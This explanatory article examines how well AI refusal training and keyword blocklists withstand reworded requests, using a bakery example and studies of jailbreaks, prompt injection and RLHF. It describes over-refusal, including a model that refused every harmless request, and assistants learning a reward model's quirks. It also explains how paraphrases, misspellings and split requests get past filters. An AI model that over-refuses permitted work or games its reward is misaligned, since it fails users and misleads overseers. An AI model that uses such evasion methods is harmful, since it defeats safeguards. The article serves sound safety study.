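# How well refusal training holds up against users who rephrase their requests

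## What is refusal training, and what counts as getting round it?

Refusal training teaches an AI chat model to decline requests its developer has ruled out, such as requests for help building a weapon or running a fraud. Leading models reliably decline such requests, according to *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), a study of how models handle requests to break rules. But some users reword a refused request, and sometimes the reworded version works. A *jailbreak* is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to do something its developer used training or other safeguards to prevent.

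### The knowledge comes before the refusal

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, acquires most of what it knows in a first stage called pre-training. The developer trains the model on an enormous quantity of text to predict how each passage continues. To predict well, the model has to learn grammar, history, cookery and chemistry, including the dangerous parts of chemistry. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, write that pre-training gives models their capabilities "essentially indiscriminately".

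Afterwards, the developer teaches the model to act as an assistant and to decline some requests, largely by rewarding some answers over others. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes this later training as a way to curb harmful outputs. It adds that attackers may try to "recover or re-enable" the capabilities behind those outputs, which is possible only if the capabilities remain after the training.

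Suppose a bakery called Quillby's keeps the recipe for its ginger biscuit secret. It builds a chat assistant for its website from a model whose training data included the bakery's archive, which contained the recipe. Before launch, Quillby's trains the assistant never to reveal the recipe, and the assistant now politely declines when a customer asks for it. This refusal training changed how the assistant responds to the question, but the recipe remains in the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine every answer.

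Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, tested this idea on a subject where anyone can check the answers. They took Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which date from 2024, and made them treat mathematics as forbidden. After a short round of extra training on examples of refusals, the version with 70 billion weights refused 95.5% of a set of grade-school word problems. The researchers then tried eight known jailbreaks and marked the answers that came back. They defined the "jailbreak tax" as

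tax = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀,

where A₀ is the model's accuracy before anyone taught it to refuse, and A₁ is its accuracy on the questions it answers once jailbroken. A model that fell from 90% to 81% would pay a tax of 10%. All the jailbreaks got past the refusals. The best of them cost little or no accuracy, while the worst cost up to 92% of it.

A model cannot use mathematical ability it has lost, so the near-zero figures mean that this ability survived refusal training. The high figures are a reason to read other studies carefully, since a jailbreak can produce a bad answer. The researchers installed these refusals themselves, presumably with much less effort than a commercial developer spends, so the experiment is better evidence that knowledge survives refusal training than that commercial refusals are easy to get past.

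For comparison, Rathi and Radford built models that actually lacked a body of knowledge. They removed medical material from the pre-training text, one word fragment at a time, and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights on the rest. The largest scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions but maintained its performance in other subjects. An ordinary model could have matched its grasp of medical text with roughly one seven-thousandth of the computing. Rewording a request can't extract a recipe that the model never learned. However, medicine was only a stand-in for dangerous subjects, and these models are tiny next to commercial ones. Filtering also requires accurate labels for what to remove across a vast quantity of text, a practical obstacle that *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies. Most leading developers do some filtering, but they still depend on teaching models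 to withhold some of what the models know.

### Jailbreaks, patches and filters

Suppose Quillby's has forty secret recipes. A customer who finds a wording that gets only the ginger biscuit recipe has a narrow jailbreak. A *universal jailbreak* is one technique that works on most of the forbidden requests in a domain, which here means most of the forty recipes. Definitions vary a little. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a policy paper from a Washington think tank, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works on many different requests, potentially in unrelated domains. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, uses the term for a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours.

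When Quillby's learns of a jailbreak, it can issue a *patch*, which is a change to the training data, a classifier or a rule that stops the known technique. Anthropic did so in June 2026, after outside researchers reported a way past the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5. The simplest tool is a *blocklist*, a list of words, phrases or text patterns that the system checks for, blocking any request or answer that contains one. A *classifier* is more flexible. It is a separate model, or a small detector that reads the main model's internal activity, trained to flag harmful requests or answers. Developers usually run several such protections together with monitoring and account checks, a combination called *layered safeguards*.

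All of these can cause *over-refusal*, which means refusing or blocking a harmless request. For example, the assistant, trained to guard the ingredients, might refuse to tell a customer with an allergy whether the ginger biscuit contains nuts. Pattison and colleagues give two examples from earlier work: a question about Harry Potter's criminal history, and a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for.

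Refusals can come from sources other than refusal training. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates three sources: a classifier that stops the request before or while the model writes an answer, a refusal that the model writes, and a filter that checks the answer afterwards. On a set of harmless questions chosen because they look toxic, the classifier in front of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 blocked 17.4%, and the model wrote a refusal to a further 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for nearly three quarters of the over-refusal. A published refusal rate may therefore be a poor measure of refusal training, and when a user gets past the model's own refusal, a filter may still block the answer.

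### Prompts, planted documents and altered weights

Jailbreaks are often confused with two other attacks. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish the three by what the attacker controls.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user and controls only the prompts. At Quillby's, the attacker is a customer who tries one phrasing after another in the chat window.

An attacker can carry out an *indirect prompt injection* without using the system, by planting instructions in a document or web page that the model will read on someone else's behalf. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the application. Approving a CV is an ordinary request for such a system, so refusal training gives the model no reason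 to refuse. The problem is that the request comes from the applicant, and a language model has no built-in way to separate its operator's instructions from the text it is reading.

In *fine-tuning circumvention*, the attacker retrains the model until it stops refusing. The attacker needs a copy of the weights or access to a service that lets customers adjust them. An employee who left Quillby's with a copy of the model could retrain it this way, and nothing on the bakery's website would prevent it.

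The subject here is the user who has only prompts to work with.

### Who tries, and how much one success matters

Many of these users have no harmful purpose. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in mid-2024 and analysed answers from 906 who used chatbots at least weekly. Just over a quarter said they had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. Entertainment (121 people), testing the chatbot's limits (129) and wanting a specific piece of information (120) were about equally common motives, and some people named more than one. One respondent wrote that the chatbot "had interpreted my input incorrectly and I was doing nothing wrong". These self-reports do not show how often the attempts worked. Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "jailbreaking"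 is the right word for what may mostly be people exploring a new technology.

People whom a model refuses for poor reasons have an obvious motive to rephrase. Pattison and colleagues used a language model to generate requests for help in evading rules that are unjust, absurd or wrongly imposed, such as a housing policy that discriminates by family status. Across 18 model configurations, the models refused 75.4% of these requests. In most cases they engaged with why the rule didn't deserve to be followed, but still declined to help. A developer might defend some of these refusals, and invented cases don't show how often real users meet the problem. Still, the results suggest that some people who reword requests have a fair complaint.

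In *red-teaming*, researchers try to break safeguards with the developer's permission. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards to $50,000. Applicants must pass a selection process and sign a confidentiality agreement.

Other users are the ones the safeguards exist to stop. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals and commercial spyware vendors, and the more sophisticated of them test Anthropic's safeguards continuously. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such users are.

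One success in a thousand attempts hardly matters if the result is a rude limerick, but it matters a great deal if the result is the ginger biscuit recipe, because Quillby's cannot make a published recipe secret again. Biology is the extreme case. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". Blocked queries went to a less capable model, an arrangement known as a *fallback*. The company knew that this would frustrate legitimate users.

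In July 2026 Anthropic also published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks in cybersecurity. It has four components:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily others can get hold of it

If the first component is zero, the scoring stops there. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time would count as serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. An *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce an answer judged harmful, does not account for this change in the available alternatives, since the model's behaviour is the same in both cases.

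### The two kinds of error

A safeguard can let a harmful request through (a false negative) or block a harmless one (a false positive). Suppose Quillby's assistant receives 1,000 requests in a week, 50 of them for one of the secret recipes. The numbers below are invented.

| | Assistant answers | Assistant refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a secret recipe (50) | **5: harmful request let through** | 45 |
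| Harmless request (950) | 912 | **38: harmless request blocked** |

The assistant misses 10% of the recipe requests and blocks 4% of the harmless ones. Harmless requests are so much more common that they account for 38 of the 83 refusals, nearly half.

If Quillby's made the assistant stricter, leaks might fall from 5 to 1 while the number of harmless requests blocked rose from 38 to 190. The bakery would prevent four leaks but turn away 152 more customers, or 38 for each leak prevented. Assuming each leak exposes a different recipe, the change is worthwhile only if one recipe is worth more to Quillby's than the goodwill of 38 customers. Developers face the same calculation with much larger stakes. A *safety margin* is the band of probably harmless requests that they set a classifier to block so that they can be surer of catching the harmful ones.

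The evidence is mixed on whether a safer model must also refuse more harmless requests, a problem known as over-refusal. Pattison and colleagues cite an earlier study of 32 models that found a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety and over-refusal, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. They conclude that the trade-off looks structural. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found essentially no relation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones (r = −0.032). Over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and several models almost never complied with harmful requests.

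The two studies used different models and measures, so neither disproves the other. The newer result also fits the bakery's arithmetic. Making one assistant stricter reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a second assistant may make fewer errors of both kinds because it is better at telling the requests apart. The over-refusing models in the newer study seemed to react more to surface signs of risk than to what the user wanted. At Quillby's, such a model would refuse to answer the customer with the allergy because the question contained the word "ingredients".

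## Why not simply block dangerous words and phrases?

A blocklist blocks any message that contains a listed word, phrase or pattern. It needs no training, and Quillby's could write one covering its forty secret recipes in an afternoon. But refusing a question because it contains the word "ingredients" is a mistake when a trained model does it, and a blocklist does this by design.

### How a blocklist works

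The simplest kind of filter looks for an exact match. If Quillby's lists "ginger biscuit recipe", the software blocks any message that contains that exact phrase. Capital letters usually make no difference, but word order does, so "the recipe for ginger biscuits" gets through.

Listing single words catches more than listing phrases, but the software then needs a rule for where a word begins and ends. Suppose the secret ingredient in the bakery's fruit cake is rum. Software that looks for the letters "rum" anywhere will block customers who ask about crumbs or crumpets. If it matches only whole words, those customers get their answers, but the entry "biscuit" no longer matches "biscuits".

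*Stemming* reduces each word to a root before the software compares it with the list, so one entry covers "bake", "baked" and "baking". The method is crude. For example, Porter's algorithm, a standard stemmer from 1980, gives "universe" and "university" the same root.

A *regular expression* is a pattern that describes many strings of text. Quillby's could write one that matches "ginger" followed within five words by "biscuit", "cookie" or "snap", singular or plural. That one pattern replaces a very long list of phrases, but it still describes only characters and their order, not what the customer wants.

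Blocklists appeal to developers because they are cheap to run, fast and predictable. Checking a message against thousands of entries takes a small fraction of the time a language model needs to answer it. The same message always gets the same result, and staff can see which entry caused a block. In *SoK*, a survey of protections against jailbreaks, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) credit rule-based filters with efficiency and transparency. They write that filters using a second language model to judge each message handle more kinds of attack but need far more computing.

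Speed matters most when there is a lot of text to filter. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a collection of web text for training models. The first filter discarded pages based only on their addresses, using a list of 4.6 million web domains and a score for suspicious words in the address, weighted by severity. The remaining pages then went through steps that required more computation.

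Commercial AI products have also used blocklists. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes text blocklists "across a variety of categories" in an image generator that the company was adding to ChatGPT. Villa, Mirza and Pöpper inferred from differences in response times, in *Exposing the Guardrails* (2025), that the previous version had relied on a blocklist, whereas DALL·E 3 also used a language model to revise and filter prompts.

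### The same request in other words

A list of blocked words matches characters rather than meaning, so a customer can ask for the ginger biscuit recipe without triggering it. The customer can use synonyms, another language or a misspelling, describe the biscuit without naming it, or spread the question over several messages, none of which contains anything suspicious. The assistant can still understand these requests because its training text was full of synonyms, translations, typing errors and roundabout descriptions.

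The number of possible wordings grows very quickly with the number of places where the wording can vary. Suppose a request has ten places where the user can choose among five words or short phrases without changing the meaning. That gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 versions of the request. A blocklist containing a thousand of them as complete sentences would cover about 0.01%.

Instead of listing whole sentences, a developer could write a regular expression that accepts any of the five choices in each slot. Its fifty short entries would cover all 9,765,625 versions. But the developer has to think of every choice. If users have a sixth choice for each slot, there are 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 versions, and the pattern matches (5/6)¹⁰ of them, or about 16%. Even that figure overstates how well the filter works, because one unlisted choice in one slot is enough to get past it, and a user whose request has just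 failed does not pick the next wording at random.

Online moderators faced this problem long before chat models became popular. Political activists in China used homophones of censored words to get past keyword matching on the social network Weibo, according to 2015 research summarised in *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022).

*All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) measured how such changes affected seven hate-speech detectors. The researchers altered hateful posts by changing spellings, adding or removing spaces, and appending unrelated harmless words. The detectors were trained classifiers rather than word lists, but five of them processed text as whole words. A word these five had never seen gave them almost no information, much as a misspelled word fails to match a list.

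The researchers scored the detectors with F1, a measure that combines the share of hateful posts found with the share of flags that were correct, where 1 is perfect. The five word-based detectors started between 0.36 and 0.79. When the researchers removed the spaces and added a single friendly word, all five fell to 0.01 or lower. The other two detectors, which worked on short runs of characters, both started at 0.75 and fell only to 0.52 and 0.55.

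Developers can undo some of these changes. A spell-checker restored much of the performance that several detectors had lost to typing errors, and software can easily turn digits that stand in for letters back into letters. A blocklist could use the same repairs, but they wouldn't help against a paraphrase, because its words are already spelled correctly.

Hateful posts also had to remain legible to human readers, which limited how far people could distort them. A jailbreak prompt has to be legible to the model instead, so the more languages and indirect descriptions the model can interpret, the more wordings a blocklist has to cover.

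OpenAI had a similar problem with images when people testing an early version of DALL·E 3 found harmless words that produced pictures the company wanted to prevent. OpenAI calls these words "visual synonyms" and concludes that they make several layers of protection necessary. The early version also drew public figures whom the user had not named. Checking the prompt against a list of names can't catch that, so OpenAI added a classifier that examines the finished image. It also extended its list of names.

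In his December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises developers to be wary of "deny-listing", another name for the same technique. A filter might block a phrase that attackers commonly use, but he writes that there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack". He is discussing prompt injection, but his reasoning also applies to jailbreaks, because the filter compares wording while the model responds to meaning, whether the text was planted by an attacker or typed by a user. If anything, a user in a chat window has the easier task, since each refusal appears at once and the user can try again.

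His main remedy is to limit what the system can do, for example by denying it access to sensitive tools while it handles a stranger's text, so that a successful injection does little damage. This remedy is less transferable because restricting the assistant's tools doesn't help when the harm lies in the answer itself, as it does with the ginger biscuit recipe.

### Innocent requests with the same words

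A developer can catch more rewordings by blocking broader terms. In the example with ten slots, one slot probably names the subject of the request. Blocking the five names for that subject would stop all 9,765,625 versions, but it would also stop everyone else who mentions the subject.

A larger share of a word filter's blocks are mistakes when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a chat service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a listed word appears in 60% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones. The filter then blocks 60 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about one block in 84 is correct. The other 40 harmful requests still get through.

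The word in this example is a good clue, since it is 120 times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones. But harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by a much larger ratio here than at Quillby's. For half the blocks to be correct, the word could appear in only 60 of the 999,900 harmless requests, or about one in 17,000.

Blocking only requests that contain two listed words together reduces the number of harmless requests blocked, but it also lets more harmful ones through. Suppose the second word is as common as the first among both harmful and harmless requests, and that the two occur independently. The filter now blocks 36 harmful requests and 25 harmless ones, so most of its blocks are correct, but it misses 64 of the 100 harmful requests. Independence is also an optimistic assumption, because words on the same subject tend to appear together. If half the harmless requests that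 contain the first word also contain the second, the filter blocks 2,500 harmless requests.

The best-documented real case is C4, a large training dataset of English web text that Google researchers built from an April 2019 snapshot of the web. To remove offensive material, they discarded every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

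Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined what the list had removed. It cut the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million, or about 8%, but removed 21% of the text. The discarded documents were on average more than three times as long as those it kept, presumably because a longer document has more chances to contain a listed word. For the same reason, a chatbot that blocked listed words would be more likely to reject a message containing a long pasted report.

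Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the discarded documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics. The list also removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. These rates are rough because the researchers assigned dialects with a statistical model built from tweets. They also note that people can write hateful or lewd text without using any listed word, and they recommend against using blocklists to clean web text.

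A list of obscure chemical names would probably block a much smaller share of ordinary conversation than C4's list, which contained many words that people use casually. But many of the people it blocked would be students and chemists. Each error also does more harm in a chat service, where blocking a medical question leaves someone without an answer, than in a dataset of 365 million documents, which can do without one more page about medicine.

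Trained filters can have a milder form of the same problem. In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues found that adding a swear word to "I love you" raised its score on Google's toxicity detector from 0.02 to 0.77. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) reports that newer filters still react to words such as "bomb" in harmless contexts.

### Keyword filters under test in 2026

In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested how well a filter blocks reworded attacks. Maiorano built small simulated chat services and protected one with eight regular expressions that matched the phrasing of well-known jailbreaks. On a fixed set of test attacks, the filter stopped all six jailbreaks and both attempts to extract the service's hidden instructions.

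Maiorano then assembled a broader set of 60 attacks and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write five paraphrases of each, with instructions to keep the attack's aim but avoid words likely to trigger a filter.

| Attack | Originals blocked | Paraphrases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Attempts to extract hidden instructions | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
| All attacks, including kinds the filter did not target | 6 of 60 (10%) | 5 of 300 (2%) |

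The filter's block rate fell most before any paraphrasing, from every jailbreak in the small set to only 20% of those in the broader one. Paraphrasing then removed most of the remaining protection. The samples are small, and the 20% figure is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 8% to 42%. A drop after paraphrasing was also close to inevitable because the paraphraser was instructed to avoid trigger words, although a user who suspects a keyword filter would do the same. Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 paraphrases to confirm that they kept the original aim. Because the services were simulated, the results measure what got past the filter, not how much harm a real model would then have done.

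Maiorano also put the filter in front of a real model, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, found the same block rates, and concluded that the model's own safety training added nothing measurable on these attacks. That conclusion looks shaky because the test recognised a written refusal only by one fixed phrase, so it would have missed any refusal Gemini worded differently. An earlier version of the test counted ordinary replies as refusals because it searched for "I'm sorry", which was part of the simulated service's standard reply to everything.

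*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, November 2026) compared seven small models with downloadable weights, most of them from 2024. It tested a keyword filter on two of them, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. With the filter, the share of 20 attack prompts that an automatic judge scored as successful fell from 50% to 35% on Mistral and from 45% to 25% on Llama.

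Those percentages amount to ten successes falling to seven, and nine falling to five. Half the prompts used disguised text and half used role-play. The researchers had written the filter's nine patterns to catch both, so the test favoured the filter. The filter blocked none of ten harmless prompts, but this is weak evidence, because a filter that wrongly blocked one harmless request in five would still pass such a test about one time in nine. A standing instruction to refuse harmful requests however they were framed worked better than the filter, with attack success rates of 10% and 5%. The researchers did not measure how many harmless requests that instruction led the models to refuse.

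All these figures depend on the judge, which was itself a phrase list. It counted a reply as a refusal if the reply contained a listed refusal phrase or was shorter than 50 characters, and as a successful attack otherwise. The list contained only straight apostrophes, so it missed some refusals written with curly ones. At least 80 of the 472 "successes" in the full seven-model comparison were refusals missed this way, including 49 from Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models in the filter test. The judge also counted an attack as successful when the model had merely failed to decode a disguised request. For Llama-3.1-8B across all 250 prompts, the attack success rate was 40.8% with this judge and 18.4% with a language model as judge. Niloy and Rahaman describe the filter results as provisional, and the results are too weak to show how much a keyword filter helps.

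A language model is not always better than a list of phrases at judging whether a reply is a refusal. *INSEP* (2026), which presents a method for stopping people from removing a model's refusals by altering its weights, compared the two on 500 harmful prompts. On replies from a model protected by a rival method, the phrase matcher and the language model agreed only 65% of the time, largely because the matcher missed evasive replies that never answered the question. On replies from the model protected by INSEP, they agreed 88% of the time, and the language model was wrong in 37 of the roughly 60 disagreements. In one, it recorded a refusal although the reply gave step-by-step instructions for stealing a neighbour's Christmas decorations, along with a note about the law.

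### What lists do well

Lists work best on text that has a fixed form. If Quillby's assistant has access to a supplier's password, software can check every answer for that exact password. A password has no synonyms, and innocent customers have no reason to mention it. A user might still persuade the assistant to spell it backwards, so the bakery would do better to keep the password from the assistant. Regular expressions suit phone numbers and email addresses, which follow predictable patterns. Wang and colleagues mention a tool that uses regular expressions to find such personal details.

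A list can also serve as a stopgap after someone discovers a jailbreak. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* on models current at the time, including GPT-4o. They gave a language model one successful example from each of several jailbreak strategies, along with many machine-generated imitations. The model wrote regular expressions to match them, then revised the expressions to avoid blocking a set of harmless prompts. The success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell more than fifteenfold.

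The researchers then altered the strategies, as an attacker might after being blocked by the new filter. The regular expressions did much worse on these variants, while a classifier retrained on the same examples held up far better. An emergency list may therefore be useful for the hours or days it takes to build a more robust defense, especially if many people are copying the same prompt from one web page.

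A match can also be useful as one signal among several. In the example with a million requests, a request containing the listed word has about a 1.2% chance of being harmful, compared with 0.01% for a request picked at random. A 1.2% chance is too low to justify blocking the request, but the service could send the 5,060 matching requests to a slower, more accurate classifier, which would then examine only about 0.5% of the traffic.

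*Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a blocklist and a classifier to keep dangerous material out of a model's training text. In the last stage of pre-training, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the classifier as a second step reduced this to 4.96%, which kept nearly half of the documents the blocklist alone would have removed.

If the service uses the list to choose which requests the classifier examines, harmful requests without a listed word never reach the classifier. In the chat example, that is 40 of the 100 harmful requests. To catch them, the service needs something that examines every request and responds to what it means. The model that answers the requests already does both, which is a reason to teach it to refuse.

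## How does reinforcement learning teach a model to refuse?

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, software scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. To teach a model to refuse, a developer has to make refusals score higher than harmful answers. Developers usually start by training the model on example answers, then use people's comparisons between answers to build an automatic scorer, and finally use that scorer to train the model further. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this procedure to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

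### Examples and comparisons

In the first stage, *supervised fine-tuning*, people write good answers to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate them. Quillby's might write polite refusals to requests for its secret recipes and ordinary answers to questions about opening hours. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. Training reduces −log π(y|x), which is small when the model is likely to give the example answer. InstructGPT's examples covered about 13,000 prompts.

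Examples show the model what a good answer looks like, but not which other answers are bad or how bad they are. Developers get that information by having the model write several answers to the same prompt and asking people to rank them. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, and ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

The developer then uses the comparisons to train a *reward model*, which reads a prompt and an answer and produces a score. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores with choices:

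P(rater prefers y_w to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, y_w is the answer the rater preferred (the "winner"), and y_l is the other one (the "loser"). The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training reduces the average of this loss over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

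Suppose a rater prefers a polite refusal to an answer that reveals the ginger biscuit recipe. If the reward model gives both answers the same score, the predicted chance of the rater's choice is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If the refusal scores two points higher, the chance is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it.

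The scores can't be better than the human judgments they are based on. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time across all kinds of requests.

### Rewarding answers while limiting drift

Next, the model answers a fresh set of prompts and the reward model scores the answers. An algorithm called *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) then adjusts the model's weights in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to write or rank answers at this stage. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts for it.

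Because the reward model is imperfect, training can also favour answers that score well for the wrong reasons. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured this at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained an assistant against one and checked its answers with the other. The two reward models broadly agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the independent one, a sign that the assistant was learning the quirks of the reward model it was trained against.

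To limit this problem, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In its basic form, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

over the training prompts and the answers the model gives to them. Here π is the model in training, and π_ref is the *reference model*, the fixed copy from the end of supervised fine-tuning. The logarithm is positive for an answer that has become more likely than it was in the reference model. Its average over the model's answers is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far the two models' probabilities differ. The positive number β sets the price of that difference. (InstructGPT's main version also had a term that preserved its performance on ordinary text.)

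### How far a reward moves the refusal rate

For any one training prompt, the probabilities that maximise this objective have an exact form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why π* is the best choice, substitute it into the objective, which for this prompt then equals

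β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the model being trained. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so the objective is highest when π = π*.

In other words, the best model keeps the reference model's probabilities but reweights them. Suppose that after supervised fine-tuning, Quillby's assistant refuses a particular request for the ginger biscuit recipe 10% of the time and reveals the recipe the other 90%. Suppose too that every refusal gets the same score, and every answer with the recipe gets a score lower by Δ. The new refusal rate is

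0.1 · e^(Δ/β) / (0.1 · e^(Δ/β) + 0.9).

With β = 1, the results are as follows.

| Reward gap Δ | Refusals | Answers that reveal the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9 in 10 |
| 2 | 45% | about 1 in 2 |
| 5 | 94.3% | about 1 in 17 |
| 10 | 99.96% | about 1 in 2,400 |
| 20 | 99.999998% | about 1 in 54 million |

For a gap of 5, e⁵ is about 148, so the refusal rate is 14.8 / (14.8 + 0.9), or 94.3%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same gap means raters prefer the refusal by odds of 148 to 1. With β = 1, training therefore multiplies the assistant's starting odds of refusing by the raters' odds of preferring a refusal. Halving β has the same effect as doubling the gap.

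No finite gap produces a refusal rate of 100%, because the exponential is always positive and an answer that was possible in the reference model therefore remains possible. If each reply is an independent draw, a customer who sends the same request 12 times to the assistant with a gap of 5 has a slightly better than even chance of getting the recipe. With a gap of 10, the customer would need about 1,700 attempts for the same chance.

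The result also depends on how often the assistant refused before reinforcement learning. If it had refused only 0.1% of the time, a gap of 5 would raise that to just 13%. Even 13% would be hard to reach, because training can reward only the answers that the model produces. In eight attempts, a model that refuses 10% of the time has a 57% chance of refusing at least once, while one that refuses 0.1% of the time has a chance below 1%. This is one reason to begin with supervised examples of refusals.

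The formula describes an ideal result on a prompt used in training. Real training stops before reaching the ideal, and the same weights have to handle every prompt. The formula guarantees nothing about prompts outside the training set. Training often carries over to them anyway. InstructGPT, for example, could follow some instructions in other languages, although more than 96% of its training data was in English. But refusals carry over less reliably to indirect or deceptive wording. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, attribute this weakness to shallow training.

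### What human raters reward

This procedure favours refusal only if the raters do. When users asked InstructGPT for something potentially harmful, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness during training, but they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. At Quillby's, raters who cared only about helpfulness would prefer the recipe to a refusal. With a gap of 5 in the recipe's favour, training would cut refusals from 10% to less than 0.1%.

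Bai, Jones and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, raters made ordinary requests and chose the better of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the assistant into harmful behaviour and chose the *worse* answer, which the reward model was then trained to score lower. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, so the two sets often favoured opposite kinds of answer. Reward models trained on both learned to favour helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. Assistants trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour.

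Human comparisons can also teach a model to refuse too much. OpenAI researchers describe an extreme case in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). Their first model trained on human safety comparisons produced no unsafe answers in their tests, but it also refused every harmless request. Too few of the comparisons ranked the refusal of a harmless request low, so the reward model learned to favor refusals without learning when to penalize them.

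### Written principles and detailed rules

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report in *Constitutional AI* that Anthropic's raters had similarly rewarded evasive answers. The resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and after one objectionable question it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The researchers wanted an assistant that declined harmful requests and explained why.

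Researchers replaced human judgments of harm with those of a language model guided by about ten written principles. First, a model trained only to be helpful answered harmful prompts, criticised its answers against a principle and rewrote them. The researchers used the final rewrites for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model then wrote pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and a language model picked the better answer in each pair according to a principle. The researchers used those choices and human comparisons of helpfulness to train the reward model for reinforcement learning.

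Raters who compared the assistants judged the new one less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. However, the researchers had told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas earlier raters had rewarded evasion. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the new instructions rather than from AI feedback.

A principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves much to the judging model's discretion, as Mu and colleagues point out. Their alternative, *rule-based rewards*, breaks a policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and a formula combines the estimates:

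total reward = r_helpful(x, y) + Σ wᵢφᵢ(x, y).

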